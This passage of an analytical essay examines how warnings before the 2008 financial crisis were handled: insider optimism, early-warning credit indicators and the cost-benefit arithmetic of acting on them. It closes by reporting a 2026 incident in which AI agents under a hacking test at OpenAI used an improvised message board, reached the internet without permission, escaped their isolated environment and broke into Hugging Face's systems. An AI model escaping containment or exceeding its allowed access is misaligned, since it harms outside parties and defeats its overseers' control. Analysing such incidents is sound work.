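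A warning may also reach someone who has the power to act but thinks the job belongs to another body. In 1997 Congress's auditors recommended a broad review of how dealers sold derivatives. Rubin replied for the Working Group in March 1998 that it would not do the review and that "each financial regulatory agency will continue to decide its appropriate role". Two months later, when the CFTC began to decide its own role, he joined the Fed and the SEC in objecting and said that the matter belonged to the whole regulatory community and Congress. Each agency's letter may describe that agency's role correctly, so finding this kind of failure requires collecting the letters from every agency and checking whether any agency accepted the task.

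## The view that insiders honestly misjudged the odds

Perhaps most insiders believed what they said about house prices and were wrong. Officials who thought the danger was small would have had little reason to ask which agency should deal with it, and bankers who thought so would have had no warning to suppress. This explanation makes two claims that need separate evidence: that insiders were sincere, and that their estimate was reasonable given what they could have known.

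Foote, Gerardi and Willen argued in detail in *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* (2012) that insiders honestly misjudged the odds. All three worked for the Federal Reserve, so they had some interest in a theory that doesn't blame anyone's motives, but much of their evidence comes from documents that banks wrote before the crash.

The view that insiders honestly misjudged the odds contradicts the popular view that they knowingly sold bad mortgages to borrowers and investors who didn't understand them. Expiring teaser rates, for example, explain fewer of the foreclosures than many people think. Of the borrowers who lost their homes between 2007 and 2010, 84 percent were making the same monthly payment when they first fell behind as when they took out the loan, and only 12 percent were making a higher one. Investors also received data on individual loans, including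 a code that showed whether the lender had checked the borrower's income and assets, so those who bought loans with unchecked incomes knew what they were buying.

However, disclosure had limits. Bowen found that Citigroup was selling loans that did not meet the standards it had promised, and a buyer could not have learned this from any code.

### What Lehman's analysts predicted

Foote and colleagues reproduce a forecast that Lehman Brothers analysts published in August 2005. The analysts projected losses on a pool of new subprime loans under five assumptions about house prices.

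| Scenario | House prices | Probability | Loss on the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Rise 11% a year | 15% | 1.4% |
| Strong (unnamed in the original) | Rise 8% a year | 15% | 3.2% |
| Base | Growth slows to 5% a year by the end of 2005 | 50% | 5.6% |
| Pessimistic | Flat for three years, then rise 5% a year | 15% | 11.1% |
| Meltdown | Fall 5% a year for three years, then rise 5% a year | 5% | 17.1% |

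The last column was fairly accurate. By 2012, forecasters expected losses of about 22 percent on similar loans from the second half of 2005, after prices had fallen further than the total of about 14 percent implied by the meltdown scenario.

The analysts' mistake was in the probabilities they assigned. They gave an 80 percent chance to house prices rising by at least 5 percent a year, and a 5 percent chance to the only scenario in which any top-rated slice of a subprime deal was at risk.

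Multiplying each loss by its probability and adding the results gives an expected loss of 6.0 percent. The next table shows how the expected loss changes if the meltdown is more likely and the other four scenarios keep their relative weights. The last column replaces Lehman's estimate of the loss in a meltdown with the 22 percent that forecasters later expected.

| Chance of meltdown | Expected loss, using Lehman's 17.1% | Expected loss, using 22% |
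|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.0% | 6.3% |
| 20% | 7.8% | 8.7% |
| 50% | 11.3% | 13.7% |

Making the meltdown ten times as likely only about doubles the expected loss on the whole pool, but it has a much larger effect on some of the slices. A slice that absorbs losses between $12 million and $17 million on a $100 million pool, for example, loses nothing in the first four scenarios and everything in the fifth. Its expected loss therefore equals the probability of a meltdown, whether that is 5, 20 or 50 percent. If the slice pays 10 percent more interest over its life than a safe bond, it looks like a good investment at the first probability and a bad one at the other two. Two investors could agree about every loan in the pool and still make opposite decisions about the slice because they disagreed about the probability of a meltdown.

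*Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis* (Gerardi, Lehnert, Sherlund and Willen, 2008) examined the same distinction with the equation df/dt = df/dp × dp/dt, where f is foreclosures, p is house prices and t is time. The growth in foreclosures depends on how strongly they respond to prices and on how fast prices change, and analysts could have misjudged either term. Almost all the subprime loans in the available data dated from 1998 to 2004, when prices were not falling, but the paper found that estimating the first term was still possible, "although not necessarily easy". An analyst who knew how prices would move could have predicted a large rise in foreclosures from 2007.

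Lehman Brothers was open with the rating agency Standard & Poor's about the danger of falling house prices. *Securitized Products Businesses* (2005), its presentation to the agency that October, listed a review of house-price stress cases among the aims of the meeting. Analysts at other banks also knew how much depended on house prices, but they stayed hopeful for a long time. In their research notes, JPMorgan analysts reported "early stabilization signs" in December 2006 and wrote "Near bottom" in September 2007, before opening their November 2007 note with "UGLY!"

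These documents are good evidence that insiders understood the loans, but weaker evidence that they believed the stated probabilities. Lehman sold mortgage bonds, so it had an incentive not to tell clients that a meltdown was as likely as not. We have to judge what insiders believed by what they did when they were not selling anything.

### How reasonable the optimism was

Even if the analysts were sincere, they could have been careless. Foote and colleagues accept that the forecasts look very optimistic beside the historical record. Shiller had calculated that house prices rose by less than 1 percent a year after inflation between 1890 and 2004. Lehman's base case of 5 percent, before inflation, was well above what that record would suggest, and Foote and colleagues call its two best cases "almost euphoric".

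John Paulson, a hedge fund manager with no experience in mortgages, made about $15 billion by betting against subprime bonds. His firm worked from a chart of past house prices, which suggested that prices would have to fall almost 40 percent to return to their trend. Anyone at Lehman could have drawn the same chart. But people remember Paulson because he won, and no one can tell from such a chart when prices will return to trend, or whether the trend itself has changed.

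Professional economists did not give bankers a clear answer either. Gerardi, Foote and Willen's paper *Reasonable People Did Disagree* reviews what economists wrote about housing during the boom. Their reply to critics, *Answering the Bloggers* (Atlanta Fed, 2010), divides the economists into optimists, pessimists and agnostics. According to the Boston Fed's 2010 summary of the paper, the pessimists who warned of a bubble were a minority. Others made well-reasoned arguments against them, and most research took no firm position.

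Some of the warnings were also wrong in their details. Several economists expected the worst bubbles in cities where zoning or geography limited building, because builders could not meet demand there. Many of the largest price swings instead came in cities with construction booms. Gerardi and colleagues concluded that economic theory offers little guidance on the correct price of a house, and that the optimistic forecasts of 2005 were "not ex ante unreasonable", meaning not unreasonable at the time.

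This is a fair defence of someone who thought prices would probably keep rising, but a poor one of someone who was 95 percent sure they would not fall steeply. If most experts are unsure, a careful reader should be unsure too. Suppose four out of five experts think a steep fall is 5 percent likely and the fifth thinks it is 70 percent likely. A reader who cannot tell which of them is right, and so weights them equally, should put the chance at 18 percent, which is high enough to make the slice in the earlier example a bad investment.

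The defence also excuses investors more than it excuses their regulators. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short comment on the paper by Foote and colleagues, objected that mortgage regulators remain to blame even if a great many investors made the same mistake. Regulators are supposed to consider what will happen to everyone else if investors' bets fail.

### What UBS knew on different floors

The honest-error explanation is weakest for CDOs, which banks built from the lower-rated slices of mortgage bonds. Investors lost money on fewer than a tenth of the top-rated mortgage bonds that banks issued in 2006 without a government-backed guarantor, but on about nine-tenths of the top-rated slices of that year's mortgage CDOs. Banks had kept many of these CDO slices.

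Foote and colleagues trace the difference to the methods of two groups of analysts. Mortgage analysts modelled each loan and could work out what a fall in house prices would do to thousands of borrowers at once. CDO analysts looked at how the prices of default insurance on the lower-rated bonds had moved in the past. Those bonds had never failed in large numbers at the same time, so the analysts assumed they would not in future.

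This assumption greatly changed the estimated risk. Suppose a CDO holds 100 lower-rated bonds, each with a 5 percent chance of failing, and its top slice loses money only if more than 20 fail. If the bonds fail independently, the chance of a loss is less than one in 10 million. If they all fail in the same housing crash, it is one in 20. Lehman's forecast was closer to the second case, because its meltdown scenario included massive losses on all but the highest-rated slices of subprime deals across the country. A bank could therefore have accepted Lehman's optimistic 5 percent and still seen that the top slices of these CDOs did not deserve the highest rating.

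In 2005, mortgage analysts at the Swiss bank UBS gave a presentation subtitled "Its (Almost) All About Home Prices", and at the height of the boom they published reports showing that even a small fall in prices would wipe out the lower-rated bonds. UBS was also creating CDOs from such bonds and investing heavily in them. By June 2008 it had lost $38.2 billion on mortgages.

Foote and colleagues say they do not know why the mortgage analysts did not tell others at UBS. The analysts may have had no reason to speak up, or nobody may have listened. Either possibility would point to the explanations based on careers and divided responsibility, but within a single firm. Misjudging the odds of a crash is an understandable error, but it does not explain why nobody at UBS put the two pieces of research together.

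### What mortgage bankers did with their own money

Foote and colleagues also argue that the companies closest to subprime lending lost the most, which would be odd if they had been cheating outsiders. Citigroup had lost $42.9 billion by June 2008 and Merrill Lynch $37.1 billion. But a bank's losses fall mainly on its shareholders, and employees keep the bonuses they have already received, so traders could still have sold bonds they knew were bad.

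*Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) avoids this problem by examining the traders' own home purchases. A banker who expected a crash might hide that view at work, but would have no reason to buy a second house.

They used public records to trace the homes of 400 people who worked in mortgage securitisation. They took the names from the registration list of the industry's largest conference, held in Las Vegas in early 2006. Most of the 400 were middle managers, such as vice presidents and managing directors, and the researchers deliberately included many from firms at the centre of the crisis. For comparison, they also traced the homes of 400 analysts who covered large companies other than homebuilders, and 400 lawyers who did not specialise in property. The analysts worked for similar firms and had also done well in the boom, but had no special knowledge of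 mortgages.

If the managers had seen the crash coming, they should have sold homes in 2004–06 or at least avoided buying more, but they did neither. The table shows what homeowners in each group did in 2005.

| Group | Homes sold without a replacement, per 100 owners | Second homes bought or moves to a costlier home, per 100 owners |
|---|---|---|
| Securitisation managers | 2.4 | 12.1 |
| Company analysts | 4.4 | 7.0 |
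| Lawyers | 6.0 | 8.2 |

Adjusted for age and for whether people already owned several homes, the gap in purchases between managers and analysts was unlikely to be due to chance, but the gap between managers and lawyers could have been. Managers were especially eager buyers in Southern California, where the boom was larger than in New York.

The managers' choices cost them money. Cheng and colleagues estimated what each person would have earned by keeping the homes they owned in 2000 and buying no others. Against that baseline, the managers' trades had done 2.7 percentage points worse than the analysts' by the end of 2010. Managers at firms that issued mortgage securities did worse than those at firms that invested in them, although one would expect issuers to have known more about any hidden problems.

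Rising incomes might instead explain these purchases. Among those who bought homes, managers' average reported income rose from about $246,000 in 2000–03 to $339,000 in 2004–06, a larger rise than the analysts had. But people who knew that their bonuses were about to disappear should have bought cheaper homes relative to their income, and there was little sign of this. They also did not borrow a larger share of the price than the others, as they might have done to leave a lender with the losses. Many of the homes bought during the boom were back on the market in 2007 and 2008, when managers were losing their jobs.

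The study does not rule out that some managers bet against housing in other ways, such as by selling homebuilders' shares short, although this was costly and an imperfect hedge. The managers were also not subprime borrowers, so their housing decisions are weak evidence of what they thought of subprime loans. And a few managers could have foreseen the crash without noticeably changing the averages. If one in twenty had foreseen it and bought nothing, the purchase rate would have fallen by only about half a home per 100 owners.

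In an early draft, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2012) also reported that property lawyers had done better with their homes than the managers, which suggests that some people close to the market could see trouble. But the comparison does not appear in the published article, so it deserves little weight.

### Bank executives' losses and gains

*Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2010) studied the chief executives of 95 large American banks and other lenders. At the end of 2006, the typical chief executive held shares and options in the bank worth more than eight times that year's pay. A chief executive who expected the bank to collapse should have wanted to sell.

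More than three-quarters of the chief executives reported no share sales by the end of 2008. On average, they lost $31.5 million on their shares, about half of the shares' earlier value. A few executives with enormous holdings raised that average, and the median loss was $5.1 million. Fahlenbrach and Stulz also searched for financial contracts that would have protected the executives against a fall in the share price. They found none, and the law required executives to report any they held.

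Holding on to shares is weaker evidence of sincerity than buying a house, because a chief executive who sells heavily alarms investors and may face prosecution for insider trading. Some executives may have had doubts but felt unable to sell. Still, few people would knowingly lose half of such a fortune without trying to save more of it.

Bear Stearns and Lehman seem to contradict this view. Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010) added up the gains of the ten top executives at the two firms. According to figures in The Baseline Scenario's *The Myth of Dick Fuld* (2009), these executives had taken out about $246 million each, four-fifths of it by selling shares. Fuld, Lehman's chief executive, was supposed to have lost $1 billion by keeping shares that became worthless. Bebchuk and colleagues wrote in the Financial Times article *Bankers Had Cashed In Before the Music Stopped* that the executives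 were "richly rewarded for, not financially devastated by" their leadership.

The two studies measure different things, so both results can be true of one person. Fahlenbrach and Stulz count what executives lost after the end of 2006 on the shares they still had, while Bebchuk and colleagues count what executives had taken out since 2000. If an executive took out $25 million a year for eight years and still held $150 million of shares when the firm failed, the first method would show a loss of $150 million and the second a gain of $200 million.

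The first result, that executives sold shares steadily over nine years, does not show that they foresaw the crash. Nobody sold shares in 2001 because they expected the events of 2008, and people with most of their wealth in one company have ordinary reasons to sell some of it. A sudden rush to sell in 2006 would have been more suspicious.

The second result concerns whether risk-taking paid. Suppose a more cautious executive would have taken out $10 million a year for the same eight years and ended with $60 million in shares that kept their value. The total would be $140 million, $60 million less than the executive whose firm failed received. An executive could therefore gain from taking the risk without foreseeing or wanting a crash. Bebchuk and colleagues wrote only that the influence of incentives "should not be dismissed but rather taken seriously", in a passage that Bhagat and Bolton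 quote in *Bank Executive Compensation and Capital Requirements Reform*.

Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no sign that banks did better when their chief executives had more at stake, and if anything they did worse. They concluded that these executives took risks they thought were good for shareholders. That may be right, but what is good for shareholders can be bad for everyone else. Shareholders in a bank with $3 of capital for every $100 of assets receive all the profit from a successful gamble and can lose no more than $3, while lenders or taxpayers bear any further losses.

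### Sincere beliefs that pay helped to shape

In *Paid to Fail* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2010), Bebchuk and colleagues asked whether the firms' decisions came from errors of judgement or flawed incentives. They may have come from both. People who profit from a belief can come to hold it sincerely, as in Bénabou's model of denial. Economists call this motivated belief. Cheng and colleagues cite an experiment with bank loan officers as evidence that badly designed pay can distort people's beliefs, and note that their own results are consistent with this.

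Motivated belief fits several of the findings better than deception or an unbiased mistake does. Deception does not explain why mortgage managers bought more homes than analysts did. An unbiased mistake does not explain why the people whose income depended most on housing were also the most confident about it, or why issuers did worse than investors. Motivated belief also fits the pattern of errors in Lehman's forecast. Lehman's analysts could check their loss estimates against data on thousands of loans, but no data could prove their 5 percent chance of a meltdown wrong, so if their hopes influenced any of the figures, it was probably that one.

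None of this proves that pay shaped insiders' beliefs. People who are optimistic about housing may be more likely to take jobs in mortgages. Others may have become optimistic through experience, since most of the risky loans made before 2006 had performed well for at least two years. An analyst who had seen pessimists be wrong every year since 2002 could have stopped listening to them without any financial incentive. Separating these explanations would require comparing people with the same data and experience but different pay, and neither the home purchases nor the share sales allow that comparison.

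### What sincerity leaves unexplained

The home purchases make it very unlikely that most people in mortgage securitisation expected a crash and sold the bonds anyway. The Lehman forecast rules out the excuse that nobody could have known how badly the loans would perform if prices fell. The evidence leaves open many explanations between these two.

Insiders could sincerely believe that house prices would keep rising and still know about other problems. Bowen's managers may have held that belief, but they also had his figures on defective loans. Believing that rising prices would cover any losses may even have made such reports easier to ignore, because a missing document costs the bank nothing if the borrower can always sell the house at a profit.

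The studies also cover only bankers, not the officials who supervised them. Nobody appears to have traced the home purchases of Federal Reserve staff. The nearest evidence is what officials said in closed meetings, where they were not trying to sell bonds. Susan Bies seems to have been sincere when she expressed little worry about the banks in June 2005, but she could have asked the Fed's examiners to check whether she was right.

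If sincere optimism was the main problem, some popular reforms would do little. Since the crisis, American law has required many lenders to keep part of the risk on the loans they sell, to give them a reason to check those loans. Foote and colleagues point out that lenders who expect prices to rise will gladly keep that risk, as many banks did before 2007. They recommend instead that housing finance be made to withstand large swings in prices. A regulator who had required banks to hold enough capital to survive Lehman's meltdown scenario would not have needed to know whether its probability was 5 percent or 50 percent.

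## Could a sound warning have been told from a false alarm?

Extra capital has a cost, and a regulator who demands it after every warning will often impose that cost unnecessarily. Whether officials should have acted before 2007 therefore depends partly on whether they could have told sound warnings from false ones. Some officials who fought the crisis think nobody can tell them apart. Timothy Geithner ran the Federal Reserve Bank of New York when Lehman failed and became Treasury secretary four months later. He wrote in his 2014 memoir that financial crises "cannot be reliably anticipated or preempted" (quoted in *Predictable Financial Crises*, Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues, 2022). Hank Paulson, the Treasury secretary in 2008, said he strongly believed that the cause, timing and severity of crises were unpredictable.

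### The case for doubting warnings

Some economic theory supports Geithner and Paulson. A bank that could repay all its lenders over time may still fail if they all demand their money at once, and each lender has a reason to demand it if she expects the others to. A run can therefore start with a rumour, or without anything that anyone could have seen in advance.

Forecasters of collapse also have a poor record. The economist Ravi Batra had a bestseller in 1987 called *The Great Depression of 1990*, but no depression came. In the mid-2000s, the IMF gave a credible warning that the dollar could collapse, but that did not happen either.

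Statistical models also give false alarms. *Banking crises and recessions*, a Bank of England paper, describes a model for predicting both. Between 1981 and 2005, up to 90 percent of its predictions of a banking crisis were wrong, even though the model was built on data from those years, which should have made them easier to predict. It did much better after 2005, but those years were very unusual.

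The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office advised IMF staff to be more willing to err on the side of emphasising risks in the most important economies. Staff replied that this could encourage a "pro-forma recitation of risks", which would produce more false alarms and weaken the IMF's influence. Their fear is reasonable, because a report that lists twenty dangers every six months protects its authors whatever happens, but a finance minister can't tell from it which danger to worry about.

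### The credit gap

The best answer to these doubts was available before the crisis. In *Asset prices, financial and monetary stability* (2002), Borio and Lowe looked for signs that had preceded earlier banking crises. Both worked at the Bank for International Settlements, which provides banking services and research to central banks.

Most earlier studies had measured how fast credit grew in a single year. Borio and Lowe thought that trouble built up over several years, so they took the total credit owed by a country's households and businesses, as a share of national output, and compared it with its own trend. They called the difference the credit gap. If the trend for next year is 91 percent of output and credit reaches 96 percent, the gap is 5 percentage points. A gap of that size can result from one year of very fast credit growth or several years of fairly fast growth.

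Borio and Lowe had data on 34 countries from 1960 to 1999, with 38 crises. To use only what an official would have known at the time, they calculated each year's trend from data up to that year. At a one-year horizon, a credit gap of more than 4 points signaled 79 percent of the crises and gave false signals about 18 percent of the time. The 79 percent slightly overstates how often the signal gave advance warning, because it includes signals that appeared only in the year of the crisis, when it was too late to do much.

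Borio and Lowe then required share prices to be at least 40 percent above trend as well. False signals fell to less than 5 percent, but the combined signal predicted only 42 percent of the crises. It missed several in Latin America and South East Asia, where property seems to have mattered more than shares. They would have preferred property prices, since property is the main collateral for bank loans, but most countries had no long record of them.

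Borio and White presented better results at Jackson Hole in August 2003, using data from 20 industrial countries and 15 episodes of banking trouble between 1974 and 1999. Their signal required credit to be 4 points above its trend and share prices to be 60 percent above theirs. Over a horizon of three to five years, it caught 73 percent of the episodes and was wrong only 1 percent of the time. They concluded that the "cry wolf" problem was "not that serious".

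That was too confident. The 73 percent is 11 of 15 episodes, and several of these occurred within a few years of each other around 1990. Borio and White also tested the thresholds on the same history the thresholds came from, so a rule that fits those 11 crises may not fit the next one.

Their explanation of the pattern was at least as useful as the numbers. They noted that measures of perceived risk fall during a boom and are sometimes lowest near its peak, when the danger is greatest. Low inflation can make this worse, because a central bank that watches only inflation has no reason to raise interest rates. On this view, the calm markets that reassured Kohn in 2005 were what one would expect before a crisis.

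Yet Borio and White accepted a main premise of the insiders' case. They wrote that new financial instruments had "clearly allowed the greater dispersion of risk" and had made the system more resilient to outside shocks. An official persuaded by their paper would have worried about a credit boom but might not have asked who held the mortgage bonds.

### The danger zone

Greenwood, Hanson, Andrei Shleifer and Jakob Ahm Sørensen later studied the same pattern with much more data, covering 42 countries from 1950 to 2016 and 50 crises. They counted an episode as a crisis either if bank shares fell by more than 30 percent and many banks failed, or if lenders pulled their short-term money out of banks in a panic.

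Greenwood and colleagues defined one danger zone, or "R-zone", for households and another for businesses. A country is in the household zone if, over the previous three years, household debt has risen by more than about 7.6 percent of national output and house prices have risen by more than about 13 percent after inflation. Those cutoffs mark the top fifth of the sample for debt growth and the top third for price growth. The business zone works the same way, with business debt and share prices.

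| Condition in a given year | Number of cases | Crisis began within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Neither credit nor asset prices growing fast | – | About 7% |
| Household danger zone | 114 | 37% |
| Business danger zone | 75 | 45% |
| Both zones at once | 19 | 79% |

Rapid growth in both credit and house prices is a much stronger warning of a crisis than rapid growth in either alone. Unusually fast credit growth by itself raised the chance of a crisis by only a few percentage points, and Greenwood and colleagues admit that this result on its own supports the sceptics. Credit or house prices can grow quickly because an economy is doing well. When both surge together, lenders are more likely to have become less careful.

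However, neither zone had appeared in the three years before 18 of the 50 crises, or 36 percent. With looser limits, which Greenwood and colleagues called the "yellow zone", the signal appeared before 41 of the 50, but only a fifth of its appearances came before a crisis. Seven of the nine crises it missed followed soon after an earlier one, when credit and prices had had little time to recover.

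The number of cases also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. A boom usually lasts several years and counts as a new case each year, and many countries boomed together before 2008. Greenwood and colleagues allowed for this when they tested whether their results could be due to chance, but the 114 household cases still provide much less evidence than 114 independent cases would.

The United States was in the household zone from 2002 to 2006. When Greenwood and colleagues also counted booms in other countries, they put the chance of an American crisis within three years at 31 percent in 2002 and 51 percent in 2006. Booms abroad mattered even more to the estimate for Germany, which was 37 percent in 2007. Germany was nowhere near either zone that year, but 33 percent of the countries in the sample were in the business zone and 36 percent were in the household zone. German banks got into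 serious trouble in 2008, partly because they had bought American mortgage bonds.

The American case also shows that whether a signal counts as a false alarm depends heavily on the counting rule. The signals of 2002 and 2003 count as false alarms because they came more than three years before the crisis began in 2007, and anyone who acted on them would have looked foolish for years.

### Tests on past data and forecasts made at the time

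Greenwood and colleagues published that 51 percent estimate in 2022, using data that included the crisis itself. Nobody had calculated it in 2006. A test on past data can show that a pattern existed, but a forecaster has to choose which pattern to rely on before knowing which one will matter.

Greenwood and colleagues narrowed this difference by setting the limits of the household zone for each year from earlier data only. Being in the zone then raised the chance of a crisis by 24 percentage points instead of 30. The household pattern became stronger when they dropped all data after 2000, so economists could have found it before the crash. But the results were weaker when they also set the limits using only data through 2000, because earlier booms had been smaller and the lower limits included milder cases.

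Other researchers have fitted models to earlier years and then tested them on the crisis. A German central bank paper by Beutel and colleagues (2018) found that simple models would have predicted the crisis of 2007–08 for many countries and that machine learning added little. The model in *Macro-financial vulnerabilities and future financial stress* (2013) would have given a warning for the United States in the second quarter of 2006, more than a year before money markets seized up. Trehan's *Predicting Crises, Part I* (2009) also found that simple measures based on asset markets could have given early warning in the United States.

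All three came out after the crash. Researchers can hide the later data from a model, but they already know that house prices belong in it and which countries it has to flag to appear accurate. Greenwood and colleagues reply that the theory is much older than the crisis. The economists Hyman Minsky and Charles Kindleberger argued in the 1970s that lending booms tend to end in crashes.

Borio and White's rule is a fairer test, because they published it four years before the crisis. It would almost certainly have given no signal for the United States in 2005, because it left out house prices, where the boom was. American share prices, which it did include, had not yet regained their 2000 peak and were nowhere near the rule's threshold of 60 percent above trend.

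A follow-up from the same institution, *Assessing the risk of banking crises* (2009), added property prices, and the indicators then did fairly well for several of the banking systems in trouble, including the American one. The change was only partly hindsight, because Borio and Lowe had explained in 2002 why they wanted to include property prices, and the United States was one of the countries with the data. An official in 2005 who followed their reasoning could have seen the danger that the combined formula would have missed.

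### Bezemer's list of people who saw it coming

Some people did forecast a crash. In *No One Saw This Coming*, the Dutch economist Dirk Bezemer (2009) listed about a dozen of them, including Shiller, Nouriel Roubini, Dean Baker and Wynne Godley, to refute the claim in his title. He included only people who had made the prediction themselves in public, explained how they reached it, linked a fall in property prices to a wider recession, and given some idea of the timing.

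These rules exclude people who claimed only after the crash to have foreseen it. Bezemer also thought that accounting models, which track what each part of the economy lends, borrows and owes, had helped people anticipate the crisis, while the standard models used by officials had not. In the Levy Institute's *Why some economists could see the crisis coming*, he complained that policymakers left balance sheets out of their models because they believed bubbles were too hard to identify.

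But Bezemer started with people who had been right. Suppose 1,000 commentators publish forecasts, and one in eighty happens to predict a recession caused by housing, with an explanation and a rough date. A list of those who were right would have about a dozen names, even if none of them had special insight. His rules did not require him to count earlier alarms by the people he chose, or to count users of accounting models who expected no crisis.

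His rules also give more weight to accurate timing than to sound reasoning. Fred Harrison, a British writer on the list, forecast in 2005 that the property market would turn at the end of 2007 or in early 2008, which proved very accurate. But he relied on a theory that property moves in cycles of about eighteen years, which an official could reasonably have thought weak evidence, and his success does little to support accounting models. The rules also require a forecast of a recession rather than a banking collapse, so someone could qualify without mentioning banks' short-term borrowing.

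The list refutes the claim that nobody saw the crisis coming, but it would not have helped an official in 2005 decide whom to believe. For that, someone would have to compare all the forecasters who used accounting models in, say, 1995 with a similar group who did not, and score every forecast both groups made over the next fifteen years.

### When a doubtful warning is worth acting on

Geithner was probably right that nobody can anticipate crises reliably, but a precaution can be worthwhile without a reliable forecast, just as people insure houses they don't expect to burn down. Drehmann and Juselius (2013) argued in *Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crises* that indicators should be judged by how well they help officials decide whether to act, given the costs and benefits of acting.

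A crisis began in about 4 percent of the years that Greenwood and colleagues studied. Suppose an official has a signal that catches 80 percent of crises and also sounds in 20 percent of calm periods, which is close to the record of Borio and Lowe's credit gap. In 1,000 periods there will be about 40 crises and 960 calm periods. The signal will sound before 32 of the crises and in 192 of the calm periods, so the chance of a crisis when it sounds is:

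(0.04 × 0.80) / (0.04 × 0.80 + 0.96 × 0.20) = 32 / 224 ≈ 14%

Even a fairly good signal is therefore wrong six times out of seven, because calm periods are much more common than crises. A signal can still contain useful information with an error rate as high as the Bank of England model's 90 percent.

Suppose that a precaution costs 1 and would prevent a loss of 20. It is worth taking if the chance of the loss is above 5 percent, since 5 percent of 20 is 1. Lehman's analysts gave their meltdown scenario a 5 percent probability. Without a signal to consult, the official faces a 4 percent chance of the loss and should do nothing. If the signal sounds, the chance is 14 percent and the official should act, although the warning is probably wrong. If it doesn't sound, the chance is only about 1 percent.

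This calculation needs a base rate and an estimate of the harm. There have been enough banking crises to provide a base rate, but there is none for an AI catastrophe. For the harm, Greenwood and colleagues assumed, from earlier studies, that a crisis eventually costs about one and a half years of national output. They considered a strong precaution, such as much higher capital requirements for banks, that would reduce the damage by 30 percent but cost 1 percent of output for two years if no crisis was coming. Under these assumptions, officials should choose a signal sensitive enough to catch about 68 percent of crises. Doing almost nothing would make sense only if the precaution reduced the damage by about 2 percent or less.

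The conclusion depends on the 30 percent and 1 percent figures, which are guesses. Greenwood and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has rigorous estimates of what such precautions achieve. They found that economies grew at a fairly normal rate after false alarms, but their figures do not separate governments that acted from those that did nothing, so they do not show that acting on a false alarm would have done little economic harm.

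### Precautions that only partly work

A precaution that prevents half of the loss in the example saves 10 instead of 20, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of a crisis is above 10 percent. If it prevents only 30 percent of the loss, the chance has to be above about 17 percent, and the same warning of a 14 percent chance no longer justifies it.

The official could switch to a stricter signal. Suppose it catches 42 percent of crises but sounds in only 5 percent of calm periods, much like Borio and Lowe's combination of credit and share prices. When it sounds, the chance of a crisis is about 26 percent. The next table shows the net gain over 1,000 periods, which is the losses prevented minus the cost of every precaution taken.

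| When the official acts | Precaution prevents the whole loss | Precaution prevents 30% of it |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 |
| Always | −200 | −760 |
| When the sensitive signal sounds | +416 | −32 |
| When the strict signal sounds | +271 | +36 |

If the precaution works well, the sensitive signal is better despite its false alarms. Otherwise, the strict signal is better, even though it misses more than half of the crises. An official could therefore have sensibly ignored the sensitive signal in 2005 on the grounds that no available precaution would have helped much. But the official should have been able to say which precautions had been considered and why they would fail.

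Long booms make the decision harder. An American official who adopted a precaution at the start of 2002 would have paid for five years of it by the end of 2006. If a crisis costs 20 times as much as one year of the precaution, the chance of a crisis after those five years has to be above 25 percent to justify the expense, even if the precaution would prevent the whole loss. If it would prevent only 30 percent of the loss, the chance has to be above 83 percent. This favours precautions that are cheap to maintain for years over those that cause hardship from the start.

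### False alarms and lost attention

IMF staff worried that people stop listening after too many false alarms. They gave no measure of how fast this happens, but a simple calculation shows why the worry is plausible. If each alarm from the sensitive signal has a six-in-seven chance of being false, independently of the others, there is a 54 percent chance that the first four will all be false. Officials could easily conclude that the signal was useless even though it was working as designed.

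Successful precautions also make sound warnings harder to tell from false alarms. If higher capital requirements prevent a crisis, the warning looks like a false alarm to everyone who was unsure about it. Some of the false alarms that Greenwood and colleagues counted may have been warnings of crises that precautions prevented.

If officials tired of false alarms ignore half of all alarms at random, the sensitive signal's gain falls from 416 to 208, which is still better than having no signal. The greater danger is that each false alarm also makes people less likely to believe other, better warnings. If this harm equals 1 per false alarm, as much as the precaution itself, the sensitive signal's 144 extra false alarms roughly cancel its advantage over the strict one when the precaution prevents the whole loss. The harm would have to exceed about 2 per false alarm before the sensitive signal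 became worse than no signal. The IMF staff's argument is therefore a reason to prefer stricter signals, but not to ignore signals altogether.

The damage from a false alarm also depends on who gives the warning. Borio and Lowe expected that a central bank would face heavy criticism if it raised interest rates to contain a danger that turned out not to exist, so it might want to be almost certain first. They thought bank supervisors might attract less criticism for tightening their standards, and could act on weaker evidence. Stating the odds may also help, because an official who gives a 14 percent chance of a crisis has not misled anyone if none comes, while one who says a crisis is coming will be harder to believe the next time.

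Officials can also investigate before they decide, and a warning too weak to justify a costly precaution can still justify an inquiry. Suppose the sensitive signal sounds in seven cases, one of which is real, and a precaution prevents 30 percent of the loss. Taking the precaution in all seven cases costs 7 and saves 6. If an inquiry costs 0.1 and can identify the real case, seven inquiries and one precaution cost 1.7 and still save 6. No actual inquiry would be that accurate, but asking the largest banks what mortgage bonds they held would have cost very little compared with a general rise in capital requirements.

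## How warnings have been handled inside AI companies

Frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models, should find it easier to investigate a warning about their models than the Federal Reserve found it to investigate one about mortgage bonds. The models run on computers the companies control, and the companies can stop a test at any time. But in the best-documented recent case, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, failed to investigate before deciding what to do.

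In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing left their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was measuring how well the models could hack and had turned off some of their usual safeguards, but it had not meant them to attack anyone outside the test. The damage did not spread through the wider economy, so this was not a systemic crisis. The case is still useful because several people noticed signs of trouble beforehand, and most of those signs can be dated.

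### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

Months before the breach, two OpenAI employees emailed executives that they were worried the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. Reporters saw the messages and described them in The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026).

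The later dates come from the technical report OpenAI published in August. The report's "agents" are AI models that carry out long tasks on their own.

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The activity continued |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to a hacking test whose agents were using the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
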